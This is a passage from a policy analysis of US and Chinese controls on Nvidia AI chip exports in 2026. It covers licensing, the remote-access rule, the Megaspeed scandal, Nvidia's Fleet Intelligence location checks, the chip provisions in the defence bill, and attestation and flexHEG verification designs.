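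In mid-July, BIS was licensing more buyers but deliveries remained negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). AiSeek puts H200 shipments to Chinese customers at less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter ending that month.

The first known deliveries under the case-by-case system went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James reports that Beijing required each company to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. (The House tables list 75,000 Nvidia chips for each company, so BIS may have approved more after May.) This condition leaves more of the domestic market to Chinese chip makers while still giving companies like ByteDance computing power. A government worried only about a backdoor would want sensitive users to avoid the chip. Still,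 the condition is compatible with a security motive, because it would also limit what a kill switch could disrupt on the mainland.

The condition is hard to meet under the American rule. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that want the chips in other countries, so ByteDance could not simply move its licensed H200s to Malaysia. Hong Kong is the obvious workaround. US export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020, but it has its own customs border with the mainland. A company can therefore keep chips there under its American licence without Beijing's import permit.

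That may be why so many H200s ended up in Hong Kong. In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 were in warehouses there while Beijing withheld import permits, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026). Officials occasionally let companies import some. The number is close to the 579,868 that BIS had approved by May, but it is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 a chip, probably a low estimate, the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter would be only 96,000 chips. Nvidia may not have counted the rest as sold, other companies may own them, or the sources may have overstated the stock.

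Beijing withheld the permits, reportedly because it did not want to become more dependent on American technology. Testing an H200 could not resolve that concern. The reported decisions, from the January clearances to the November hold, include no reference to a technical standard that the chip had passed or failed. Officials appear to have used discretion in deciding how many chips each company could have and where it could keep them. If they also used a technical checklist, there was no public version for Nvidia to follow.

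### China's lists for domestic processors

Chinese processor makers do have a published route to government approval, the "safe and reliable" (or "secure and reliable") evaluation that produced the list of 18 processors in December 2023. A state body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, grades each product at one of two levels, and the result lasts three years. Under procurement standards also issued in December 2023, Party and government offices from township level upwards must require evaluated processors and operating systems when they buy computers. A listed product can therefore enter a protected market, which gives companies a strong reason to hand over their designs and code.

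The evaluation is a deeper inspection than BIS requires for the H200. But because it favours Chinese design and production, it tests for control over the supply chain at least as much as for flaws. The first list included processors from Hygon, whose designs are based on technology that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, so a foreign-derived design was acceptable once a Chinese company controlled the product.

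The 2023 list covered central processors, operating systems and databases, but not AI accelerators. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the industry ministry had for the first time added AI chips, from Huawei, Cambricon and others, to a list that guides purchases by public bodies. It is unclear whether those chips went through the same review of designs and code. Their makers gained preferred access to public buyers around the time Trump was offering China the H200.

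### Market share and its causes

Estimates of how far Chinese chips have displaced Nvidia's vary with what the source counts. The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese brands made up about 30 percent of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2024, roughly 820,000 of 2.7 million. For 2025, it estimated about 41 percent for Chinese brands and about 55 percent for Nvidia. Jensen Huang, by contrast, said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, and in October that it had fallen to zero.

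IDC's annual figure includes the H20s that Nvidia sold before the restrictions, while Huang was describing only the business that remained. He was also lobbying Washington to relax its controls, so a dramatic number would help his case. Both accounts show Nvidia's position in China weakening, which is consistent with James's description of Chinese chips cornering the market by August 2026.

Security demands cannot explain the first part of this shift, because Chinese brands already had 30 percent of the market in 2024, before the cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025. By 2024 Washington had been restricting Nvidia's best chips for two years, and Beijing had been subsidising its own chip industry for a decade. Buyers who could get only slowed-down Nvidia chips, and might lose even those at the next rule change, had a good commercial reason to try Huawei.

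From mid-2025, the causes are harder to separate, because Nvidia lost orders first to the US halt on H20 sales and then to Chinese purchasing guidance. Concerns about backdoors gave officials a reason to intervene quickly and probably made some companies hesitate, but the Chinese restrictions from September onwards are more consistent with industrial policy than with those concerns.

In 2026, Chinese import policy replaced US export controls as the tighter limit on Nvidia's H200 sales to China. BIS had approved far more H200s by May than Beijing had let in by November, so import policy accounted for most of the lawful sales Nvidia lost that year. CNews reports that Huawei and Cambricon could not meet all of the Chinese demand, and the universities in Baptista's records were still paying for Nvidia chips that were several years old.

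## August to December 2026: from optional tool to condition of sale

By early August 2026, while Beijing was still deciding which companies could import the H200, BIS's enforcement staff had begun reviewing how Chinese AI companies used Nvidia chips in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that the staff were drawing up two lists. One was of countries where black markets moved restricted chips into China, and the other was of countries where Chinese companies legally rented chips in local data centres.

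### A review of lawful rentals

The trigger was Kimi K3, a model released in July by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally, and of also using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The model's quality is weak evidence for either charge, because a company can train a good model on smuggled, rented or lawfully bought chips. Remote use was legal, so if Moonshot had only rented Blackwell chips in Thailand, catching more smugglers would not have stopped it.

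BIS had already tried to narrow the gap. In June it confirmed that companies based in China need a licence for controlled chips wherever they put them, according to the legal alert *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). Exporters therefore had to trace a buyer's ultimate owners. The requirement still did not cover chips that a Chinese company rented from a Malaysian one. The Commerce Department had also drafted a rule to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand, then shelved it.

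It was unclear whether BIS could regulate chip rentals. Its powers had developed around goods that cross borders, and in 2014 it had repeated its 2009 opinion that cloud computing was not an export. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill that would give BIS explicit power to regulate foreign companies' use of controlled chips over the internet. The House had passed the bill, but the Senate had not done so by August.

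### Whom the remote-access rule binds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went ahead without the statute. It filed a rule on 16 November that took effect on publication three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s or 200 of the newer B300s.

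Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to such a data centre. BIS will review applications case by case. A data centre operator also needs a licence if it takes on enough Chinese customers after buying its chips. An operator that already had that many when BIS published the rule must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

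The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that sites are linked if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Suppose a cloud company rents 500 H200s to Chinese customers at a site in Johor and 400 more at one in Thailand. The sites supply 7.9 million and 6.3 million TPP, so neither reaches the threshold alone. If they are linked, the total is 14.2 million and the company needs a licence.

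A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers and stay below the threshold at every one, as long as the providers had no other large Chinese customers. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 3,500 chips. They would matter much less for running a finished model, because each site could serve users independently.

### What a provider has to verify

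The main check is on ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chip exporters and data centres to find out whether anyone in the listed places owns or controls their customers, even through other companies. For a customer registered in Singapore, the provider would have to trace the shareholdings to the ultimate parent company and find out where it is based. It would also have to add up the computing power all its Chinese customers use, since the threshold depends on the total.

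Under US export rules, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider therefore can't protect itself by not asking. But ownership records may not give a clear answer. New Matrix, the server assembler with the empty office, shared individual owners with companies connected to a blacklisted firm, and BIS still approved it.

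An exemption for commercial recommender systems creates a harder problem. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS considers them less of a threat than advanced AI models, but both can run on the same chips. A company that claims the exemption for 2,000 H100s could train a language model on them at night, and neither a location check nor a search of company records would reveal it. Enforcing the exemption properly would require verifying the workload, which is the least developed kind of check.

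The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States, and their foreign subsidiaries, are exempt if the sales are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty. The licence requirement closes much of the gap BIS left in October 2023. A seller dealing with a Malaysian shell company, like the one that bought 2,400 H100s in 2024, would now have to apply for a licence first.

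BIS also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats give governments such as Malaysia's a reason to do some of the checking that BIS has too few officers to do itself.

### A rule on uncertain legal ground

BIS avoided doubts about its powers by regulating chips rather than rental services. A licence to ship a chip to a particular kind of data centre is an ordinary export control. BIS has a weaker case for its authority when a Malaysian operator rents chips it already owns to a Chinese customer, because no chip moves. Morrison Foerster also called BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals "contestable". These doubts may explain why the rule threatens existing providers with the loss of future supplies, a penalty within BIS's established power over exports.

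The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The wording of the press release suggests some distance between BIS and a policy it now has to enforce. Three months earlier, Commerce had its own draft on Malaysia and Thailand but had not issued it.

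BIS issued the rule without seeking comments first, but companies can comment until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster urged its clients to consider commenting on the threshold and the definition of linked data centres, which are the most obvious candidates for change.

### Megaspeed

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect that it passed some of them to China and are investigating. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

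Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denies having known of any diversion. He told senators on 3 December, "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, he acknowledged that recent media reports had raised more questions and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating.

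No published finding settles the matter. *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* reports that an inquiry commissioned by Nvidia's board concluded that no company secrets or national security had been compromised. The inquiry dealt mainly with Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Huang lost his job for 11 days in November over the relationship, but it is not evidence about where any chip went.

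The best public evidence about the chips comes from Nvidia's own site inspections. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Huang told reporters there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He told senators that Megaspeed's staff seemingly "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". This is only a warning sign, since the boxes could have held anything. It also shows why network checks can't fully replace visits. A chip in a sealed box is switched off and can't sign a reply, so an inspector has to open the box to learn whether the chip is there.

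### What Reuters counted

In November Reuters published its review of Chinese projects, which had found many buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. The review drew on about 150 public documents, including procurement notices, contracts, investment plans and company disclosures. The projects had a combined reported value of over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) and were in both wealthy coastal cities and remote western provinces. The buyers included ventures backed by local governments, regional cloud companies, state-owned engineering groups and universities.

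The 23 billion yuan total covers planned projects as well as signed contracts and finished installations, and it includes buildings and power systems along with processors, so it is not an estimate of smuggled chips. The university in Xi'an agreed to pay 437,350 yuan for each of its two H200s. At that price, 23 billion yuan would buy about 53,000 chips if all of it went to chips, so the real number was probably much lower. But buyers of smuggled chips have good reason not to publish procurement notices, and Reuters could count only the buyers that did.

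Even so, the review is more useful than another estimate based on interviews with sellers, because anyone who finds the same documents can check it. It also weakened the argument that Washington can identify China's buyers through a licence system. Many of these organisations had put their plans for restricted chips in writing, but BIS apparently learned of them from a news agency or not at all.

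### Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds

On 30 November, two weeks after BIS filed its rule, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which had been optional. Neoclouds are cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia described the software as a way for customers "to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It already covered more than 100,000 deployed data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia said the number was growing. For comparison, BIS had approved the sale of about 580,000 H200s to China alone by May.

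The other measures were mostly about people and procedures:

- Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that its products are where they should be.
- It will apply the remote-access rule worldwide, and it supports a statute to back the rule.
- A new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive and the board. Nvidia was still looking for candidates outside the company.
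- The chief security officer will report directly to the chief executive.
- A new vice president for global intelligence will lead a team that works with US intelligence and national security officials.

The board had also set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes may improve how Nvidia screens its buyers, but they give outsiders no new evidence about a chip.

The Fleet Intelligence requirement changes the terms of sale. Until November, a company that planned to move its servers to China could decline to install the software. A foreign neocloud whose chips are not reporting now has to explain why. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, whether it would cover chips that customers already owned, or what would happen to a customer who removed the software. It also gave no error rate for the location check.

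Many buyers fall outside the requirement. The table compares it with the new licence rule for shipments.

| Buyer | Needs a BIS licence for new advanced chips? | Must use Fleet Intelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian neocloud buying Blackwell chips | Yes | Yes, and the chips can attest |
| Malaysian neocloud with H100s or H200s | Yes | Yes if older chips are included, but they report only health data |
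| Japanese neocloud | No | Yes |
| American neocloud with a site in Malaysia | No, if the sales are reported | No |
| Malaysian company that says the servers are for its own use | Yes | No |

The last row shows the most serious gap. A smuggler who sets up a shell company can describe it as a manufacturer or a software firm as easily as a cloud provider. The new licence requirement should catch some of these companies, if BIS examines them more closely than it examined New Matrix. Nvidia also left out large general cloud companies, telecoms operators, universities and the server makers that supply them all. The case against the Supermicro employees, which has the most detailed allegations, began at a server maker.

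American neoclouds are exempt from both requirements in Malaysia, though the remote-access rule still applies if they have enough Chinese customers. The exemption makes sense if the risk comes from who owns a company, but less so if the concern is that someone will physically remove the servers, because American ownership doesn't make a warehouse in Johor more secure.

The immediate reason customers install the tool may be the licence rather than the order from Nvidia. Richard Rudometkin sells servers for International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the company would promise to use the software if that "can help us get approved". He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another compliance requirement, and that the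 rules risked "vilifying an entire region". CNAS proposed a similar bargain in January 2024, with verification in return for sales. However, Malaysian buyers needed no licence before November and are now verifying to keep access they already had.

Chinese companies can still rent chips from foreign neoclouds in amounts below the threshold, but they are concerned because software on those chips will now report to Nvidia, an American company, how busy the chips are. The software doesn't show what a customer computes, and Nvidia may not learn the customer's name from it. But Chinese officials objected in 2025 to Nvidia collecting much less information than this about its buyers.

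### Huang's testimony

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, two days after House members questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chair, Tim Scott. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public and investors with his earlier denials, and he replied that the denials were not lies.

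Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, also told senators he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem was too complex, and he offered to share information with the government. His description of the problem is reasonable, since Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, who sell to resellers, and it can't inspect foreign company records or open other people's boxes. That description is also convenient for a company under investigation, because it spreads the responsibility.

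In his carefully worded central denial, he said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. This could be true even if thousands of Nvidia's chips had gone to China, because it concerns what Nvidia believed. The wording is understandable, since what a seller knew matters a great deal under export law. But senators cannot tell from it whether Nvidia was honest but misinformed or preferred not to look.

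Fleet Intelligence could reduce that uncertainty. If a customer's chips stop reporting, Nvidia will have a dated record, which will make it harder for the company to say later that it had no reason to suspect anything. The record can help others only if Nvidia shares it. On 30 November the company described a tool that customers use to answer BIS audits, but it did not promise to alert BIS when chips stop reporting.

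Members of both parties wanted more than a voluntary arrangement. Warren said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", so that officials could tell which country it went to. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored one of the chip bills, recalled that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his legislation the year before. Banks asked how the company could now say it was in favour (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

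### The chip provisions in the defence bill

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 8 December, negotiators released the merged text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026). It runs to more than 4,000 pages and contains the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act.

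According to Faisal's summary of the deal, the Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use "location tracking or inventory monitoring", as the Commerce Department decides. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) also describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill as introduced in May 2025 required a location check on every covered product within 180 days. The main difference is that inventory monitoring could now be enough, and a company can do that by having someone count its chips against a list of serial numbers.

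The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, already allowed "periodic on-site audits or inventories" and required verification only "to the maximum extent practicable". If Congress passes the final act in December 2026 and keeps that text's one-year deadline, exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027, by which time a company could have sold and moved another year's production.

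Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, made the good practical objection that periodic audits need not be random. An owner who knows that the auditor comes every March can borrow the missing servers that month or build dummies. The quoted definition doesn't require the department to prevent this, but the department could do so in its regulations by requiring audits at short notice or by using the random requests that Avellar and Grunewald proposed.

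Commerce could also accept Fleet Intelligence as inventory monitoring, although customers appear to label the sites in its inventory themselves. If Commerce wanted evidence rather than just a report, it would also have to ask for attestation and a timed reply.

The other provisions restrict sales or supervise them:

- **Blackwell ban.** The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes denial for the B300, but an agency can change its own policy in a day, as it did for the H200. A statute would take that choice away.
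- **Congressional review.** Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The 879,868 approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 became public only when Brian Mast released them in November. A review period would put such sales before Congress while it could still stop them.
- **Remote access.** The Commerce Department would have to require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS has done much of this already, so the main effect would be to put the November rule on firmer legal ground.

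The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines in China and give them 150 days to align their rules.

Neither the Blackwell ban nor the congressional review would give outsiders any new information about exported chips. Both could reduce the demand for verification of lawful sales to China by allowing fewer of them. A ban would also raise the price smugglers can charge for a Blackwell server, which would increase the need to monitor chips in Malaysia and Singapore.

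Congress had not enacted any of this by 9 December 2026. The text was due before the House Rules Committee that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new controls within days. The White House had opposed the Chip Security Act in August, but the president cannot veto one part of the defence bill without vetoing all of it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

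### Whether Nvidia's move changed the outcome

Nvidia acted too late to avert legislation. In July, senators already expected the chip measures to be added to the defence bill. By 3 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include them. Scott gave the last necessary approval that day, three days after Nvidia's announcement and just before Huang began to testify. If the company had made Fleet Intelligence compulsory in December 2025, when it first confirmed that the location software existed, it could have told the House committee that a mandate was unnecessary. Instead, its trade association told Congress in March that such mechanisms might be infeasible.

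There is little sign that the announcement shaped the text either. Audits had been acceptable since the August 2025 draft, and that flexibility came more from industry lobbying than from anything Nvidia did in November. The influence seems to have run mostly from the bill to the company. In May, Nvidia promoted Fleet Intelligence as a way to see a global fleet, monitor its health and verify the integrity of its chips. By the end of November, the same product was a tool for identity, location and BIS audits, which a Chip Security Act regulation would cover.

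Nvidia's announcement probably made the bill somewhat easier to pass. Opponents could no longer argue convincingly that location checks were infeasible when the largest chip maker was about to impose one on its own customers. Nvidia had also endorsed a statute on remote access, although observers in August had expected it to fight any such limit. But the scandal mattered much more. Shepardson and Freifeld attribute the measures' momentum to lawmakers' scrutiny after the revelations about Huang and the former Megaspeed executive, and the same scrutiny explains much of Nvidia's change of tone. The bill would very likely have reached the final text without the announcement.

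The November rule is a more immediate explanation for the requirement. It suddenly put Nvidia's customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil under a licence system, and Nvidia needed a way to persuade officials to approve them. Officials are more likely to approve a customer whose chips report their identity every day than one that offers only a signed promise. Nvidia has not explained its timing, so this is an inference from the dates and from what resellers like Rudometkin said they would do.

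Nvidia's best chance to influence the law is in the regulations that would follow it. The Commerce Department would have to choose a verification method, and Fleet Intelligence would be the obvious choice because it has over 100,000 GPUs enrolled and is free to customers. However, Nvidia currently runs the servers. CSET's proposal would fix this by having a certified third party operate the landmarks and collect the results. Customers can also alter the software, a problem that requiring a signed, timed reply from each chip would largely fix.

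## 2025 to 2026: new standards, and designs both governments could inspect

If the Commerce Department does not want to rely on Nvidia's own software to enforce the Chip Security Act, it would need a test that any chip maker could meet and an outsider could run. The groups that develop remote attestation published a lot of work in 2025 and 2026, but most of it prepared chips to resist attacks by quantum computers or served cloud companies.

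### New versions of existing standards

SPDM, the common set of messages for checking a server's parts, reached version 1.4 on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act a week earlier, but the bill can't have prompted the new version, because DMTF had released a draft for comment by December 2024. DMTF (2025) presented the update as adding support for post-quantum cryptography, meaning signatures and encryption that should withstand a quantum computer. A powerful enough quantum computer could work out a chip's private key from its public one, and anyone with the private key could forge the chip's attestation reports. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) gives the same reason for a new version of the trusted platform module, the security chip found in most PCs.

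DMTF also aligned SPDM with CNSA 2.0, the US National Security Agency's list of approved algorithms. From January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must generally support those algorithms. A government therefore changed these standards, though not through export controls. The agency named exact algorithms and set a date, and its requirements apply to customers that suppliers want to keep. The Chip Security Act specifies no accuracy, message format or error rate, so it gives a standards committee little to put in a standard.

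Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, developed in a similar way. Version 2.0, published in July 2025, was meant to provide a consistent root of trust across very different cloud hardware, including GPUs (CHIPS Alliance, 2025). It supported quantum-resistant algorithms, and version 2.1 extended that support and added better protection for stored data. Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to building Caliptra into their own chips. Nvidia contributes to the project but is not on the specification's list of companies that have made this commitment.

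Caliptra 2.0 lets a chip require two signatures on new firmware, one from the manufacturer to vouch for it and one from the owner to approve it. Beijing worries about backdoors, and if AI chips worked this way, Washington could not make Nvidia add one to a Chinese company's chips through an update unless the owner signed the update without noticing. But an owner could also refuse an update that added a location check.

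Outside reviews of Caliptra have covered more since 2023, when two consultants examined its hardware design only where they needed to. CHIPS Alliance (2025) listed the hardware code, the permanent start-up code and the firmware as audited under S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's review programme. The programme for the project's October 2026 summit, described by CHIPS Alliance (2026), included a proposal to extend S.A.F.E. records with a public log of firmware packages that nobody could rewrite unnoticed. With such a log, a buyer in Shanghai could confirm that its firmware was the same as everyone else's, which would expose a version made specially for China but not a backdoor that every customer received.

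In 2026 the IETF also approved a common format for reporting firmware and software measurements, IESG's *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Measured Component*. Like SPDM, it helps a verifier learn what a device is running but does not show where the device is.

### Drafts about location

RFC 9711, an IETF standard published in 2025, lets a device put its coordinates in a signed report. That October, Michael Richardson, who co-wrote the RATS architecture, proposed an addition. The first version, IETF's *geoAR* (2025), explains that coordinates often make good evidence but are less suitable for the relying party that has to act on the result. A bank, for example, usually needs to know whether a server is in Germany rather than its exact coordinates.

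Richardson (2026) wrote that *Geographic Attestation Results* was motivated by regulations that require computation to happen in a particular jurisdiction. The proposal standardises the location result but leaves open the method for obtaining it. In the IETF email discussion *what/where to work o geographic/positional remote attestation*, an engineer from the telecoms company Telefónica supported leaving measurement methods to other documents and perhaps other organisations.

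A separate proposal, IETF's *V-GAP* (2026), combines a check of a server's software with a check that the server is inside an approved area. Its sponsors' slides, IETF's *Privacy-Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, cite data rules in India and South Korea. By June, Krishnan's *V-PEA* (2026) described a version that supports zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A cloud company could prove that a server was in Malaysia without disclosing its address, which would make a government register of chip locations less attractive to hackers.

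Neither proposal is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it lapses after six months unless somebody renews it. In March 2026 Richardson labelled his draft as a document for the RATS working group "if adopted", and the September version was still an individual submission.

The drafts also depend on more cooperation than an export official can expect. An Indian bank wants its data kept in India and its cloud provider wants to prove that it has done so, but a smuggler who has moved a server to Shenzhen would not want to take part. BIS could still use the drafts' format for results, so that every verifier reported "in Malaysia" in the same way, but BIS would have to write its own specification for the timed reply.

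So this work has produced no shared standard for checking where an AI chip is or for showing that it has no backdoor. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for hardware that holds secret keys, covers how well the hardware protects those keys, but it cannot establish whether the designer hid a function. In April 2025, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* noted that there was not even an applicable standard for tamper protection suited to AI chips. The conclusion that no shared standard has emerged covers the attestation and root-of-trust groups, but not NIST's hardware and supply-chain work, the semiconductor industry's traceability standards or the work of TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, any of which may have been motivated differently.

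### Why Fleet Intelligence is not a standard

Nvidia decides what Fleet Intelligence measures and what counts as a pass, and it can change either. It also runs the service that checks the chips' signatures. The software can't verify anything about AMD chips, so a rule that required Fleet Intelligence by name would shut them out of the market.

Member companies agree on the text of the SPDM standard, and a customer, a rival or a government laboratory can build a tool that sends its requests. Hilland and Henning (2025), in *Updates On SPDM Specifications*, argued that a common method across technologies lowers costs and improves security. They added that open-source code for both ends of the exchange lets researchers test the standard itself.

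If BIS instead accepted each company's own location check, one chipmaker might assume a signal speed of 200 kilometres per millisecond and another 100. An eight-millisecond round trip would then place the first company's chip within 800 kilometres of the landmark and the second company's within 400. The second company's tighter limit may only reflect a riskier assumption. A standard would have to specify the assumed speed, the message the chip signs, who may run a landmark and how to report false alarms.

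Standards take time, however. SPDM took more than six years to go from its first version to an international standard, while Fleet Intelligence already covers over 100,000 GPUs. Standards can also be weak, as with SPDM 1.0, in which attestation was optional.

A feature can start as a vendor extension and later become part of a shared standard. Data-centre operators want to install their own identity certificates on devices instead of relying only on the manufacturer's, and until recently they needed a separate arrangement with each vendor. Engineers from Google and AMD described a common method to the organisers of the October 2026 summit. It works today through vendor-defined messages, and the engineers expect it to become part of SPDM 1.5. Nvidia could do the same with its timed reply, so that AMD could implement it and BIS could test it.

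### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Even with a shared location standard, Beijing could not inspect the chip's workings. The most detailed proposal for addressing both governments' doubts is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025.

In the proposed design, an AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can record it, check it against a rule and sign a statement about the result. The processor's design and code would be public. The owner could then prove a narrow claim, such as the size of a training run, without handing over the model or the data.

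Counting operations across thousands of chips shows how this would work.

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs.
2. When the chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a list of every chip that contributed and how much each one did.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.
4. At the end, the processor adds up the list and signs a statement that the total is below an agreed limit.

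The list prevents double counting. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an example in which one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips kept only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. Because the list has a separate entry for each chip, the first chip reports the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

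The processor could also respond to a timed location check, using a key that the enclosure protects better than today's chips protect their keys. The processor could not identify the customer behind a cloud account.

FlexHEG would appeal to Beijing because it would put a processor that China could inspect between Nvidia's chip and the network. This would make it harder for a hidden function in the GPU to send data out or receive a command. A timer or a signal hidden in ordinary data could still trigger the function, so flexHEG would limit what a backdoor could do but wouldn't prove that none existed.

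Updates to the guarantee processor would need signatures from an agreed number of parties. Requiring both the US and Chinese governments to sign would prevent either from adding a kill switch on its own, but it would also let either delay an urgent security fix.

Some versions contain something close to a kill switch. If the enclosure detects tampering, it can wipe the keys and permanently disable the AI chip. The study proposes keeping this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. It also describes operating licences that would stop a chip if its owner didn't renew them. Neither feature is necessary for verification if inspectors can visit, because an enclosure that makes tampering visible is then enough. A Chinese buyer would have good reason to insist on a version with only that kind of enclosure.

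### How each side could inspect the processor

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposed several ways for rival states to trust the design. Experts from both sides could review an existing design and ask its designers to justify each choice, but a subtle weakness can survive such a review. The paper cites speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a published US standard for generating random numbers. Designing the hardware jointly would make such a weakness harder to hide, because each side would see the alternatives that the other rejected.

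Both approaches also depend on openness because US export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public. Nvidia would probably need a US licence to show Chinese officials the design of a GPU.

If the two sides couldn't work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and every chip would carry both. The device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so a backdoor in one processor wouldn't work unless the other had it too. Aarne and Petrie thought the extra cost might rise from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

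If any disagreement between the processors locks the device, either government could disable it by making its own processor give wrong answers, so each would have a kill switch. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors that decide by majority vote, but acknowledge that adding suppliers may increase the risk of sabotage. A third processor would solve the problem only if Washington and Beijing could agree on a manufacturer that neither controlled.

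Inspecting the factory would be a separate job. Each bloc would keep a representative on site, separate companies would make and test the processors, and each batch would go to a randomly chosen laboratory. Inspectors would photograph the circuits of perhaps one in every thousand finished devices and compare them with the published design.

The chance of sampling at least one bad chip is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, where n is the number of bad chips. That is under 10 percent for 100 bad chips, 63 percent for 1,000, and more than 99 percent for 5,000. The method is therefore good at catching a backdoor in a whole production run, but it would probably miss one in a small batch meant for one customer. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie also propose assigning finished devices to buyers at random, so that an attacker could not direct a bad batch to a chosen customer.

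The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. The German researchers who compared chips with their design files in 2023 missed a few changes in the most modern chip. A guarantee processor should be easier to examine than a GPU because it can be much smaller and simpler.

By contrast, the US licence rule for the H200 gives Chinese officials no role in the laboratory test. They would want to take their samples after the chips have left the United States.

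### Development time and open problems

Petrie and Aarne expected a serious outside effort to cost $10 million to $100 million, far less than Nvidia's quarterly sales. They divided the work into four projects.

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
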